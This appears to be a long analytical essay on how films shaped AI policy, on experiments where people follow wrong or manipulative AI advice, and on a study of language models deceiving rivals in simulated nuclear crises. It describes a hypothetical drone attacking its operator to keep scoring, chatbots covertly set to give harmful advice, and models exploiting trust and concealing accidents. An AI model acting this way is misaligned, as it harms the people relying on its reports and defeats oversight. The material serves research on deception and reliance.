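President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported. It had been in force for less than 15 months. According to the legal alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), Trump's directive, titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", covered a long list of Biden's measures.

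### Drezner's objection and the timeline

The anecdote about the film spread more widely than the rest of the AP story. In the Fortune article *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, although they also reported that it was months in the making and that he was alarmed before he saw the film. The Independent's headline for Kilander (2023), *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, also focused on the film, though the article covered the meetings and deepfakes too.

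In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that this case shows how a small true detail turns into a false account of causes. Drezner is sympathetic to the idea that popular culture can affect policy, and has written a book that uses zombies to explain theories of international relations. The AP's reporters had good reason to include the scene, because Reed spoke on the record and readers know more about a *Mission: Impossible* film than about AI. Other outlets then built whole stories on it. The AV Club's headline said Biden "apparently" started to take AI seriously after the film. Entertainment Weekly's said he signed the order after watching it, which is accurate about the sequence but invites readers to assume a cause. Drezner found that none of these stories added any information about the order beyond what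 the AP had reported.

He also suspects that the deepfakes affected Biden more and the film affected Reed more, though he calls this speculative. Biden's remarks at the signing fit the guess about him. Kilander reported that Biden described watching a fake of himself and wondering, "When the hell did I say that?"

The film premiered on July 12, 2023, after the San Francisco meeting, so it cannot have started the administration's work on AI. Lawfare lists earlier steps, including a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) and a framework for managing AI risks (January 2023). The European Union had also been working on AI rules for more than two years, China had already issued some, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. Biden would very probably have signed some order on AI even if he had not seen the film.

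Drezner's claim is weaker if he means that the film changed nothing. Hagy and Jones could not establish when Biden saw it, and his staff were still finalizing the order four days before he signed it. The film could have made him more impatient or helped keep a particular clause in the order, most obviously the one on evading human control by deception, which roughly describes the Entity. But AI researchers had been warning about such behavior for years, and Biden's staff could easily have taken the idea from them. Without the drafts, nobody outside the White House can tell whether the film influenced the order.

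WarGames had a more visible effect on President Reagan than the 2023 film had on President Biden. Reagan asked a general a question about WarGames that officials then had to answer, and no comparable question from Biden is on record.

### The drone and its points

The other story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, talked about what autonomous weapons could do well and how they could go wrong. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's summary by Robinson and Bridgewater, covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

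In their account, Hamilton warned against relying too much on AI, which is easy to trick and can find unexpected ways to reach a goal. He gave the example of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike and sometimes refused, which cost the drone points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that "we trained the system" not to do this by taking away points, and that the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

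Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth ten points each and the operator forbids four of the strikes. The drone scores 60 if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys all ten sites. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 50, so obeying now scores higher. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower and then all ten sites, because the trainers set no penalty for destroying the tower.

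The logic works only if the drone can fire without permission. If it needs explicit permission for each strike, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it unable to strike any remaining targets. The simulation would also have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone would have to try attacking them in training before it could learn that doing so increased its reward.

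The story involves no deception. Like Skynet, the drone attacks the people who could stop it, and its destruction of the tower recalls the suspicion that HAL wanted to lose its antenna. But if the drone had really needed permission, it could have earned more points by misleading the operator, for instance by reporting that a harmless site was about to fire. That version would have been less dramatic, but an audience of officers would have learned more from it about the risk of relying on a machine's reports.

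### From the summary to the correction

Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) recounts how extracts from the Society's summary began to circulate on Twitter. On June 1 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog, later adding a note that it was a thought experiment (Willison 2023). The news site Vice published a story and later included a time-stamped log of its changes. At 8:37 that evening the editors put quotation marks around "kills" in the headline and stressed that no actual person had died. Shortly before one in the morning they added the Air Force's denial, and at 7:30 they added Hamilton's admission that he "misspoke".

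Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said the service had not run such a simulation and that it seemed Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Air Force Times (2023) also quoted her as calling the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". On June 2, the Society added a correction to its summary in which Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment," but that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

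The two explanations do not quite match. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying "we were training it in simulation", which would be untrue in any context, so his own explanation that he misspoke fits better than the claim that he was taken out of context. According to the Society, the thought experiment came from outside the military. Full Fact could not find out where, and noted in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it had no means of checking every simulation the Air Force might have run. But the only known source for the story had withdrawn it, and no evidence remained that the test took place.

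The correction came within about a day of the first big headlines, but the original version kept spreading. On June 5, PolitiFact rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), after checking an Instagram video in which a YouTuber told viewers that such a drone "had a mind of its own".

### Did Skynet make the story easier to believe?

Films shaped how people told the story. The Society's editors mentioned Skynet in their heading before any newspaper picked up the story, and wrote that the example seemed to come from a science fiction thriller. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said the Air Force had had a "Terminator movie moment". *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on the aviation blog Fear of Landing, collected five headlines. One began "SkyNet Watch", and the other four did not mention Skynet.

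These headlines show what editors expected readers to recognize, but not why readers believed the story. Readers had good reasons to believe it that had nothing to do with films. The source was the officer in charge of testing AI for the Air Force, he spoke as if he had been involved, and a respected professional society published his words. Technology leaders had just signed a letter warning that AI could cause human extinction. Vice also compared the drone to philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that makes paperclips regardless of the harm to people. Somebody familiar with that argument could have found Hamilton's story plausible without having seen *The Terminator*.

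A resemblance to a film can also make people suspicious. Full Fact noted a BBC report that several defense and AI experts were very skeptical of the early accounts. A TechCrunch writer, cited by Fear of Landing, struggled to believe that the military would train drones with such a crude scoring system. These doubters were probably as familiar with the films as anyone, but they also knew how people build such systems.

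An experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give one group the same account of the drone, mention Skynet to a random half, and ask how likely it was that the test had happened. They could test whether the plot itself matters by giving another group an equally well-sourced story whose ending no famous film has used, such as a drone that scores points by repeatedly attacking a site it has already destroyed. Without such results, the effect of films on belief in Hamilton's story remains a reasonable guess.

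### Terminators and Iron Man at the Pentagon

Like Hamilton, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown told stories about the future at the London conference. Brown, an American officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force, presented a series of scenarios written to help decision-makers think about new technology, and his audience knew they were fictional.

Defense officials had been borrowing from films for years. A few months before either of the 2023 stories, Ian Reynolds, then a predoctoral fellow at Stanford, collected examples in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (2023). He describes such references as "rhetorical repertoires", which officials use to explain what AI might do in war and what is at stake. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that can kill, and asked how people would know what was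 in such a machine's mind. His question is close to asking whether the machine is honest, although the film he took the name from is mostly about violence rather than deception.

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, used the same film to talk about competition, asking how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Campaigners against killer robots wanted to ban such weapons, but Work's question could just as easily be used to argue for building them. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who had not seen military AI at work dismissed it as science fiction and needed to believe it was real.

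Work drew on more fiction than the *Terminator* remark suggests. Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016) reported a speech in which he preferred the comparison with JARVIS, the software that helps the hero of *Iron Man* operate his armored suit while he stays in control. JARVIS is a loyal assistant, so the comparison could encourage trust. But Work also said that young officers must never believe the computer will always be right, and cited as an example Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who cheats in an unwinnable simulated battle. Among Reynolds's officials, Work most clearly tied a fictional example to advice about reliance.

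In the same speech, Work praised the novel *Ender's Game* for its picture of a commander directing distant forces through a computer network. He could have drawn a further warning from the novel, in which the commander's superiors deliberately mislead him through his screens. The boy believes he is fighting training simulations, but they are using his orders to fight a real war.

Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators draws attention away from ordinary uses of AI in data processing, intelligence analysis and decision support. His examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing data, and the software company Palantir's claim that its products were informing targeting decisions in Ukraine. His quotations show that several senior officials found science fiction useful for explaining their views, but they are weaker evidence of what those officials privately believed, since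 a speaker may mention *The Terminator* only because the audience has seen it. Reynolds is suitably cautious, writing that science fiction "appears" to orient the debate for "at least" some people in defense.

Connolly goes further in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, arguing that images of threatening robots, combined with unclear government policy, have undermined the Pentagon's ability to work with private companies. This is possible, but she doesn't test it. An engineer who refuses to work on targeting software may simply object to helping the military kill people.

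### What would show that a film changed a policy

A convincing case would start with the date the official saw the film. A White House log records the date for Reagan, but for Biden it is known only to have been a weekend at Camp David. Drafts from before and after the viewing could show whether anything changed. The best evidence would be a provision that appears soon afterwards, matches something distinctive in the film, and has no other likely source. If Biden's staff had returned from Camp David and added a rule requiring submarines to keep a sonar display that no network can alter, the rule would be hard to explain without *Dead Reckoning*. A general clause about deception is much less distinctive.

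Records made at the time, such as minutes in which an official cites the film or a memo that answers a question about it, are better evidence of why a policy changed than an interview given after the policy is complete. By then, an aide has reason to tell a good story whether or not the film mattered. Reed's remark is therefore weak evidence, like a flag from a system that flags every ship, because he could easily have said the same thing about a film that changed nothing in the order.

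Even a well-documented reaction to a film does not show what the government would have done otherwise. It can help to compare agencies that faced the same problem under leaders who had not seen the film, or other countries that adopted similar rules at about the same time. For Biden's order, the European and British activity suggests that the film was not needed to prompt some kind of action on AI, but it cannot explain the wording of each American clause. Drafts of the order might explain the wording. The public can start requesting Biden's White House records under the Presidential Records Act in January 2030, although some may stay closed for several years longer.

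## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice in security decisions

Records of what influenced a president's decisions are rare and incomplete. Researchers can learn more about trust and reliance by giving ordinary people a task, having a machine advise them, and counting how often they take the advice. In several experiments, people followed advice from a system they rated as unreliable.

### Too much reliance and too little

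Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a navy to board a ship that a system wrongly flagged, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a ship because the system missed it, which is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person.

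Both deference to automated systems and aversion to them have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people. The automated identification system failed, and the crews' established practice was to defer to its settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgment.

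A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A long run of correct reports gives people less reason to check. A system that lies only when the stakes are high would build up this kind of record.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of a military plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst,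 whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them careful. The result for the most knowledgeable group is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

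Changing an answer on advice can be reasonable, though, for someone who can hardly tell the planes apart. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice planes right, barely better than chance. Whether the changes were correct is a better sign of judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew little about AI were correct, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew a lot.

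About 36% of participants in the study called AI sinister and 43% called it dangerous, while 46% thought it more accurate than humans on balance. The least trusting participants were less inclined to follow the AI. Whether it had been extensively tested made little difference to them, but a large difference to people with above-average trust. The overall effect of trust is less certain than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, because in their regressions, which control for factors such as education and knowledge of AI, a more positive attitude to AI appears to go with slightly fewer changes.

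Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the planes, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. The estimates are about 8% and 18% when only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted and the results are adjusted for differences such as practice scores.

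Cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time, and the public 45.1%. The counts give reason to doubt Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They say the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Someone who identified a plane correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice, so the true rate of rejection is probably much lower.

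Trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets questioned AI's competence more than its intentions. They were much less likely than the public to call it sinister, but more likely to worry about its dangers and to doubt that it is more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between. Earlier surveys of American cadets and officers by the political scientist Paul Lushenko measured attitudes rather than behavior, but their results are consistent with cautious use. In Kahn and colleagues' summary, some of these respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative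 views about its proper use and oversight.

People are more easily swayed by AI advice when they cannot check it. In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, participants in simulated drone strikes briefly saw a target, then decided from memory whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

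### Advice that is wrong on purpose

The false advice in these identification tasks served no goal of the adviser, so to the participants it amounted to error. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to deception by studying a chatbot that an attacker has altered to weaken a company's security. The researchers told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that an employer had sent them a new laptop and a chatbot to help set it up. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, they secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running two antivirus programs at once.

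Participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks using the bad advice. Some had noticed nothing wrong, but others followed advice they distrusted. One participant, who disliked AI and said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, still opened two risky ports in the firewall because the chatbot recommended it. Another, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Of the nine participants who gave the chatbot low ratings for trust, five disregarded its advice and four completed the task anyway.

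A sample of 15 is too small to show how common this is, but the participants' comments help explain it. They resisted most when the advice contradicted something they already knew, for example that a work computer should lock its screen. When they had no such knowledge, distrusting the advice didn't give them an alternative plan. They also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, even if it was wrong about what to do there. An intelligence summary could similarly gain credibility by getting a ship's name, port and tonnage right, even if it misjudged the cargo.

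*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four larger experiments with just over 1,000 people in total. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. This was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time, or, in some versions, each half of the time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions included a warning that the adviser might not always be correct.

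The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on how sure they had been and whether they had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation.

| Participant's own answer | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
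| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants learned the correct answers, they relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. When they didn't, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The 61% is the most striking figure, because those participants had just learned that the adviser was wrong four times in a row. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice. But they had been very unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

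If a listener knows that an adviser is always wrong about a two-way choice, that adviser is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can do the opposite of what it advises. Few participants seem to have reasoned this way. They may have been wise not to, since an adviser that has lied four times can still tell the truth the fifth time. In the experiment with the 61% result, the adviser did so for about half of the participants.

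Participants also could not tell a lie from a mistake. When asked about the adviser that was always wrong, they gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 for how likely it was to have made errors, and 5.9 for how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead. A commander in this position would know that the reports were bad but not whether to fix the system or look for whoever benefited from them.

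The model's influence came partly from its arguments. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who talked with the model adopted its answer, against 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint. In the fourth, language models persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%, though the models' messages were about four times as long. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-3. Its 1,192 participants judged whether headlines and trivia statements were true, then received the AI's verdict, with or without a reason. False verdicts were more persuasive when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Participants who trusted AI less were not necessarily protected from being misled, but participants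 found explanations less credible when the reason did not support the conclusion.

### What happens when people learn that the AI is manipulating them

In the chatbot and adviser experiments, people had to work out for themselves that something was wrong. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) warned some participants. They had 488 Americans ask a language model for everyday advice, for example about managing money. The model had secret instructions to steer each person toward a harmful belief or choice, such as taking big financial risks. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled the tactics in each reply, such as flattery or false urgency, and explained what hidden aim they might serve.

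The warnings reduced the average shift toward the belief the model was promoting from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. They also lowered the average rating of the model's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51. Dividing this difference in ratings by the typical spread of people's answers, about 1.8 points, gives a Cohen's d of −0.84, which is a large effect.

Smith and colleagues found that the warnings reduced participants' intention to act on at least some of the advice (d = −0.52), but only about three-fifths as much as they reduced belief that the model meant well. The effect on the belief the model was promoting (0.50) was about the same size as the effect on intention to act. Some people evidently concluded that the model was acting in bad faith but still planned to use some of its advice.

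That can be reasonable, since a manipulative adviser can mix sound suggestions with harmful ones, and the question was only about "some" of the advice. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Even so, the result gives a rough idea of how much of a change in trust carries over to reliance. The effect on behavior may be smaller still, because the study measured only what people planned to do.

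These warnings were also unusually good because the researchers had the model plan its tactics in advance, so the software had a record of the tactic chosen for each reply. When they had another language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. An intelligence agency that suspected a system of misleading it would not have access to the system's plan.

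### Experts, time pressure and stakes

These experiments differ from a military crisis in who took part and in what they stood to lose.

| Study | Participants | Time limit | Stakes for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 members of the public | 7 or 10 seconds per plane | None reported |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | 7 or 10 seconds per plane | Cadets earned a little course credit for taking part |
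| Lit and colleagues | 15 people without security expertise | Participants decided when they had finished | Fixed payment |
| Jones and colleagues | Students, and adults recruited online | Up to 5 minutes per conversation | No reward for accuracy |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 adults recruited online | 7 to 10 messages | Hourly pay |
| Danry and colleagues | 1,192 adults recruited online | None reported | Hourly pay |

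None of these studies tested working intelligence analysts, and the cadets were the only participants with military training. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Only the aircraft studies imposed genuine time pressure, and nobody in any of them stood to lose anything by being wrong.

A real crisis might differ from these experiments in ways that are hard to predict. Earlier research reviewed by Horowitz and Kahn found that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, but more prone to automation bias when time is short. A missile warning combines high stakes with very little time. Expertise may help less than expected. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who claimed to know more about a subject were no better at resisting the adviser, while those who enjoyed thinking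 hard were somewhat better. Professional rules require analysts to weigh alternatives, which might encourage the same habit, but nobody in these studies worked under such rules.

### What a belief that AI lies would change

None of these experiments first convinced people that AI in general is deceptive and then observed how they used a system they had no particular reason to suspect. Someone who has watched *2001* and later reads a machine's assessment of a ship is in that situation. The belief could lead them to check the assessment, ignore it even if it is true, or act no differently, and there is some evidence for each possibility.

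The evidence for checking is the weakest, partly because the studies gave participants little chance to check. Of the 1,927 messages that participants sent while using DISARM, only 1.1% asked for sources or proof, although 28% disputed what the model had told them. Asking a manipulator for proof is a poor check, and the figure does not include anyone who looked for answers elsewhere. Lit and colleagues cut off access to the internet, and one of their participants wished for more sources before tackling an unfamiliar subject. Jones and colleagues excluded 25 people from their analysis for consulting outside sources, which would be good practice for an analyst. These studies therefore mostly show how suspicion affects people who cannot easily verify anything. That is realistic for the last minutes of a missile alert, but not for a decision about a ship that will be at sea for another week,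 when there is time to check.

There is better evidence that people also come to distrust true reports. In the fifth conversation of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the adviser that had been wrong four times defended the right answer to about half of the participants. Its bad record did not make people better at telling when it was right. If anything, the record hurt its true advice more than its false advice, though Jones and colleagues urge caution about this result. Distrust can also spread to other systems. After learning of the manipulation, participants in Smith and colleagues' study trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, whether or not they had seen the warnings.

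Even a small suspicion can justify a large loss of reliance. In the earlier example of the flagged ships, a flag from an honest system meant a 15% chance that a ship carried weapons parts. Suppose a commander now sees a 5% chance that the system flags every ship for some purpose of its own. A flag would then appear on 90.5% of the ships with parts and 9.75% of the others:

P(parts, given a flag) = (0.905 × 0.01) / (0.905 × 0.01 + 0.0975 × 0.99) ≈ 9%

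At a suspicion of 30%, the chance falls below 3%, and the commander could reasonably disregard the flag. But if the system is honest, disregarding its flags will let a real cargo through about once in every six or seven flags.

Most of the evidence, however, suggests that a general belief about AI would change little. Trust in AI did not predict which people followed wrong advice about aircraft. When Jones and colleagues did not reveal the correct answers in their third experiment, people rated the adviser that was always wrong as more deceptive than the one that was always right, but they adopted both advisers' answers equally often. Reliance fell clearly only when people had evidence about the particular adviser, either from its exposed mistakes or from warnings attached to its replies. A film provides neither kind of evidence. It might make viewers more willing to believe such evidence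 when they later see it, but no one has tested this.

Reliance on a system may not depend on the user's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that military procedures could require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the commanders who wrote the procedures would be at fault. One of Lit and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot's advice on encryption was wrong but gave it a middling rating for trust, explaining, "I trust it because I was told to use it." An officer ordered to use a system might trust it for the same reason.

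## Language models that deceived in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, each trying to win a crisis. He let the models decide whether to mislead anyone, whereas researchers had told or trained the chatbots in the earlier experiments to give false advice. All three models sometimes announced one move and made another, and they explained their reasons in writing.

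The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when the study appeared, so a system a military uses today may behave differently.

### A public signal and a separate move

Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had better technology and many more nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army.

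On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at once, and the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory. A lead of five points won the game outright. Twelve games also had a deadline, after 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. The other nine could last up to 40 turns.

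Each turn, the models were given a list of the rival's last five signals and actions, with a note on whether each action matched the signal. A major betrayal stayed on record for longer and faded gradually. A nuclear-level move also had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming, by accident, one to three steps more violent, and only the side that made the move was told that this was unintended.

### The last turn of a contest over minerals

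In one game, Claude and GPT-5.2 competed for the last accessible deposits of certain strategic minerals. The mining permits expired after turn 15, and the side with more territory at that point would get everything.

Before the last turn, GPT-5.2 had done what it signaled five times in a row, each time launching a full-scale conventional assault, so Claude's list showed five matches. Claude credited GPT-5.2 with "perfect signal-action consistency", concluded that GPT-5.2 had no incentive to change tactics, and forecast another conventional assault.

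GPT-5.2 was behind on territory. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that, with "no future turn to recover", the alternative was certain defeat. It chose a tactical nuclear strike on a military target and won the minerals. The strike scores 450 on the scale, and Claude had expected an action scoring 80.

Claude assumed in its forecast that turn 15 would be like earlier turns. But GPT-5.2 would have no use for a good reputation after that turn, so its record was a poor guide to what it would do. Similarly, many accurate reports on unimportant ships cannot rule out a lie about an important one.

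GPT-5.2 certainly benefited from its reputation, but it is less clear that it deceived Claude. The reasoning Payne quotes is about the deadline and does not show that GPT-5.2 had kept its earlier promises in order to mislead. Payne leaves open whether such surprises were intentional.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short account of the study for general readers, contains clearer evidence about Claude. In another game, Claude signaled conventional action and then launched a major nuclear escalation. It explained that the rival probably expected more restraint and that its attack "exploits that miscalculation". This explanation gives the rival's false belief as a reason for the move, which is close to what Shi and colleagues require for strategic deception.

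In one passage of the study, Payne calls the signals the only way to communicate within a turn, but in another he says that a rival sees a signal only on the following turn, next to the action it announced. If the second description is correct, a false signal could not mislead a rival about the move it described. A model could still deceive its rival, but only through the expectations it had built up on earlier turns.

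One of the study's main examples of a sudden betrayal is also weaker than it looks. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which scores 725, and Payne lists its action as full nuclear war, which scores 1,000. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack and was badly wrong. But GPT-5.2 had chosen exactly what it announced, and an accident turned the strikes into full nuclear war.

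Across all the games, GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time for minor moves, but for moves scoring between 200 and 500, they were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high.

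Part of the difference arises because he counted any action within 50 points of the signal as a match. Most of the conventional options are only 10 points apart, so a model that announced military exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) still matched its signal. A difference of one step between nuclear options usually counted as a mismatch, because most of them are at least 75 points apart. This threshold does not explain why Claude's mid-level actions so rarely fell short of its signals (3%), although accidents, which only ever increase the violence, may partly explain it.

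### Nuclear use and the unused concessions

Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
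| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. Accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. GPT-5.2 changed the most under deadlines, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and all eight of its games with a deadline.

The 95% figure may be somewhat too high because it seems to include every move that scores 450 or more, and two of the options above that level only threaten or prepare a strategic attack. A game in which a player threatened to destroy cities without firing anything could therefore count as nuclear use. Claude once chose such a threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

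Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Rivals de-escalated after 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For moves at or above the level of tactical use, the study gives 18% in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14%, in another. Payne's short account applies the 25% figure to tactical use, and news reports such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated this. These figures don't show whether nuclear moves made rivals more stubborn, because there is no figure for how often rivals de-escalated after conventional moves.

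Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose, 45 times in all, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

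The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. The side with the more violent action gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a concession could only help the rival. A real leader may save a million lives by giving up a disputed province, but the game did not reward saving lives. The scenarios also described failure as disastrous.

### Deceiving a rival and deceiving a commander

A model that deceives an opponent may still be completely honest with its own commander. Payne's models played leaders, with no commander above them. The game required them to send a public signal and choose an action, which could differ from the signal. Payne emphasizes that the models deceived without being told to, but the game's design made the possibility obvious.

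Each turn, the models also gave the researcher a private explanation of what they were about to do and why. These explanations are the main evidence that the models set out to deceive their rivals. If a model advised a real commander, the commander would read such explanations, but they might not give the true reasons. Payne had the models write their assessments and forecasts before they chose a move, so that these could not simply justify a decision already made, but the models produced the final rationale along with the decision.

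The games show that the models could work out what somebody expected and take advantage of it. A model that had a reason to mislead its own side could use the same skill. The games do not test whether any model would have such a reason, but the question matters in practice because language models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists", as Payne told Axios.

The accidents are closer to the problem of a system that omits information. In all 46, the affected model was told that its move had gone further than it intended. The game prompted it to consider telling the rival. No model ever did so explicitly, and some planned to exploit the misunderstanding. One thought its accident might pass as part of a calculated strategy and provide cover for a deliberate threat. Such silence can be deception under Ward and colleagues' broad definition, although here too the victim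 was an enemy.

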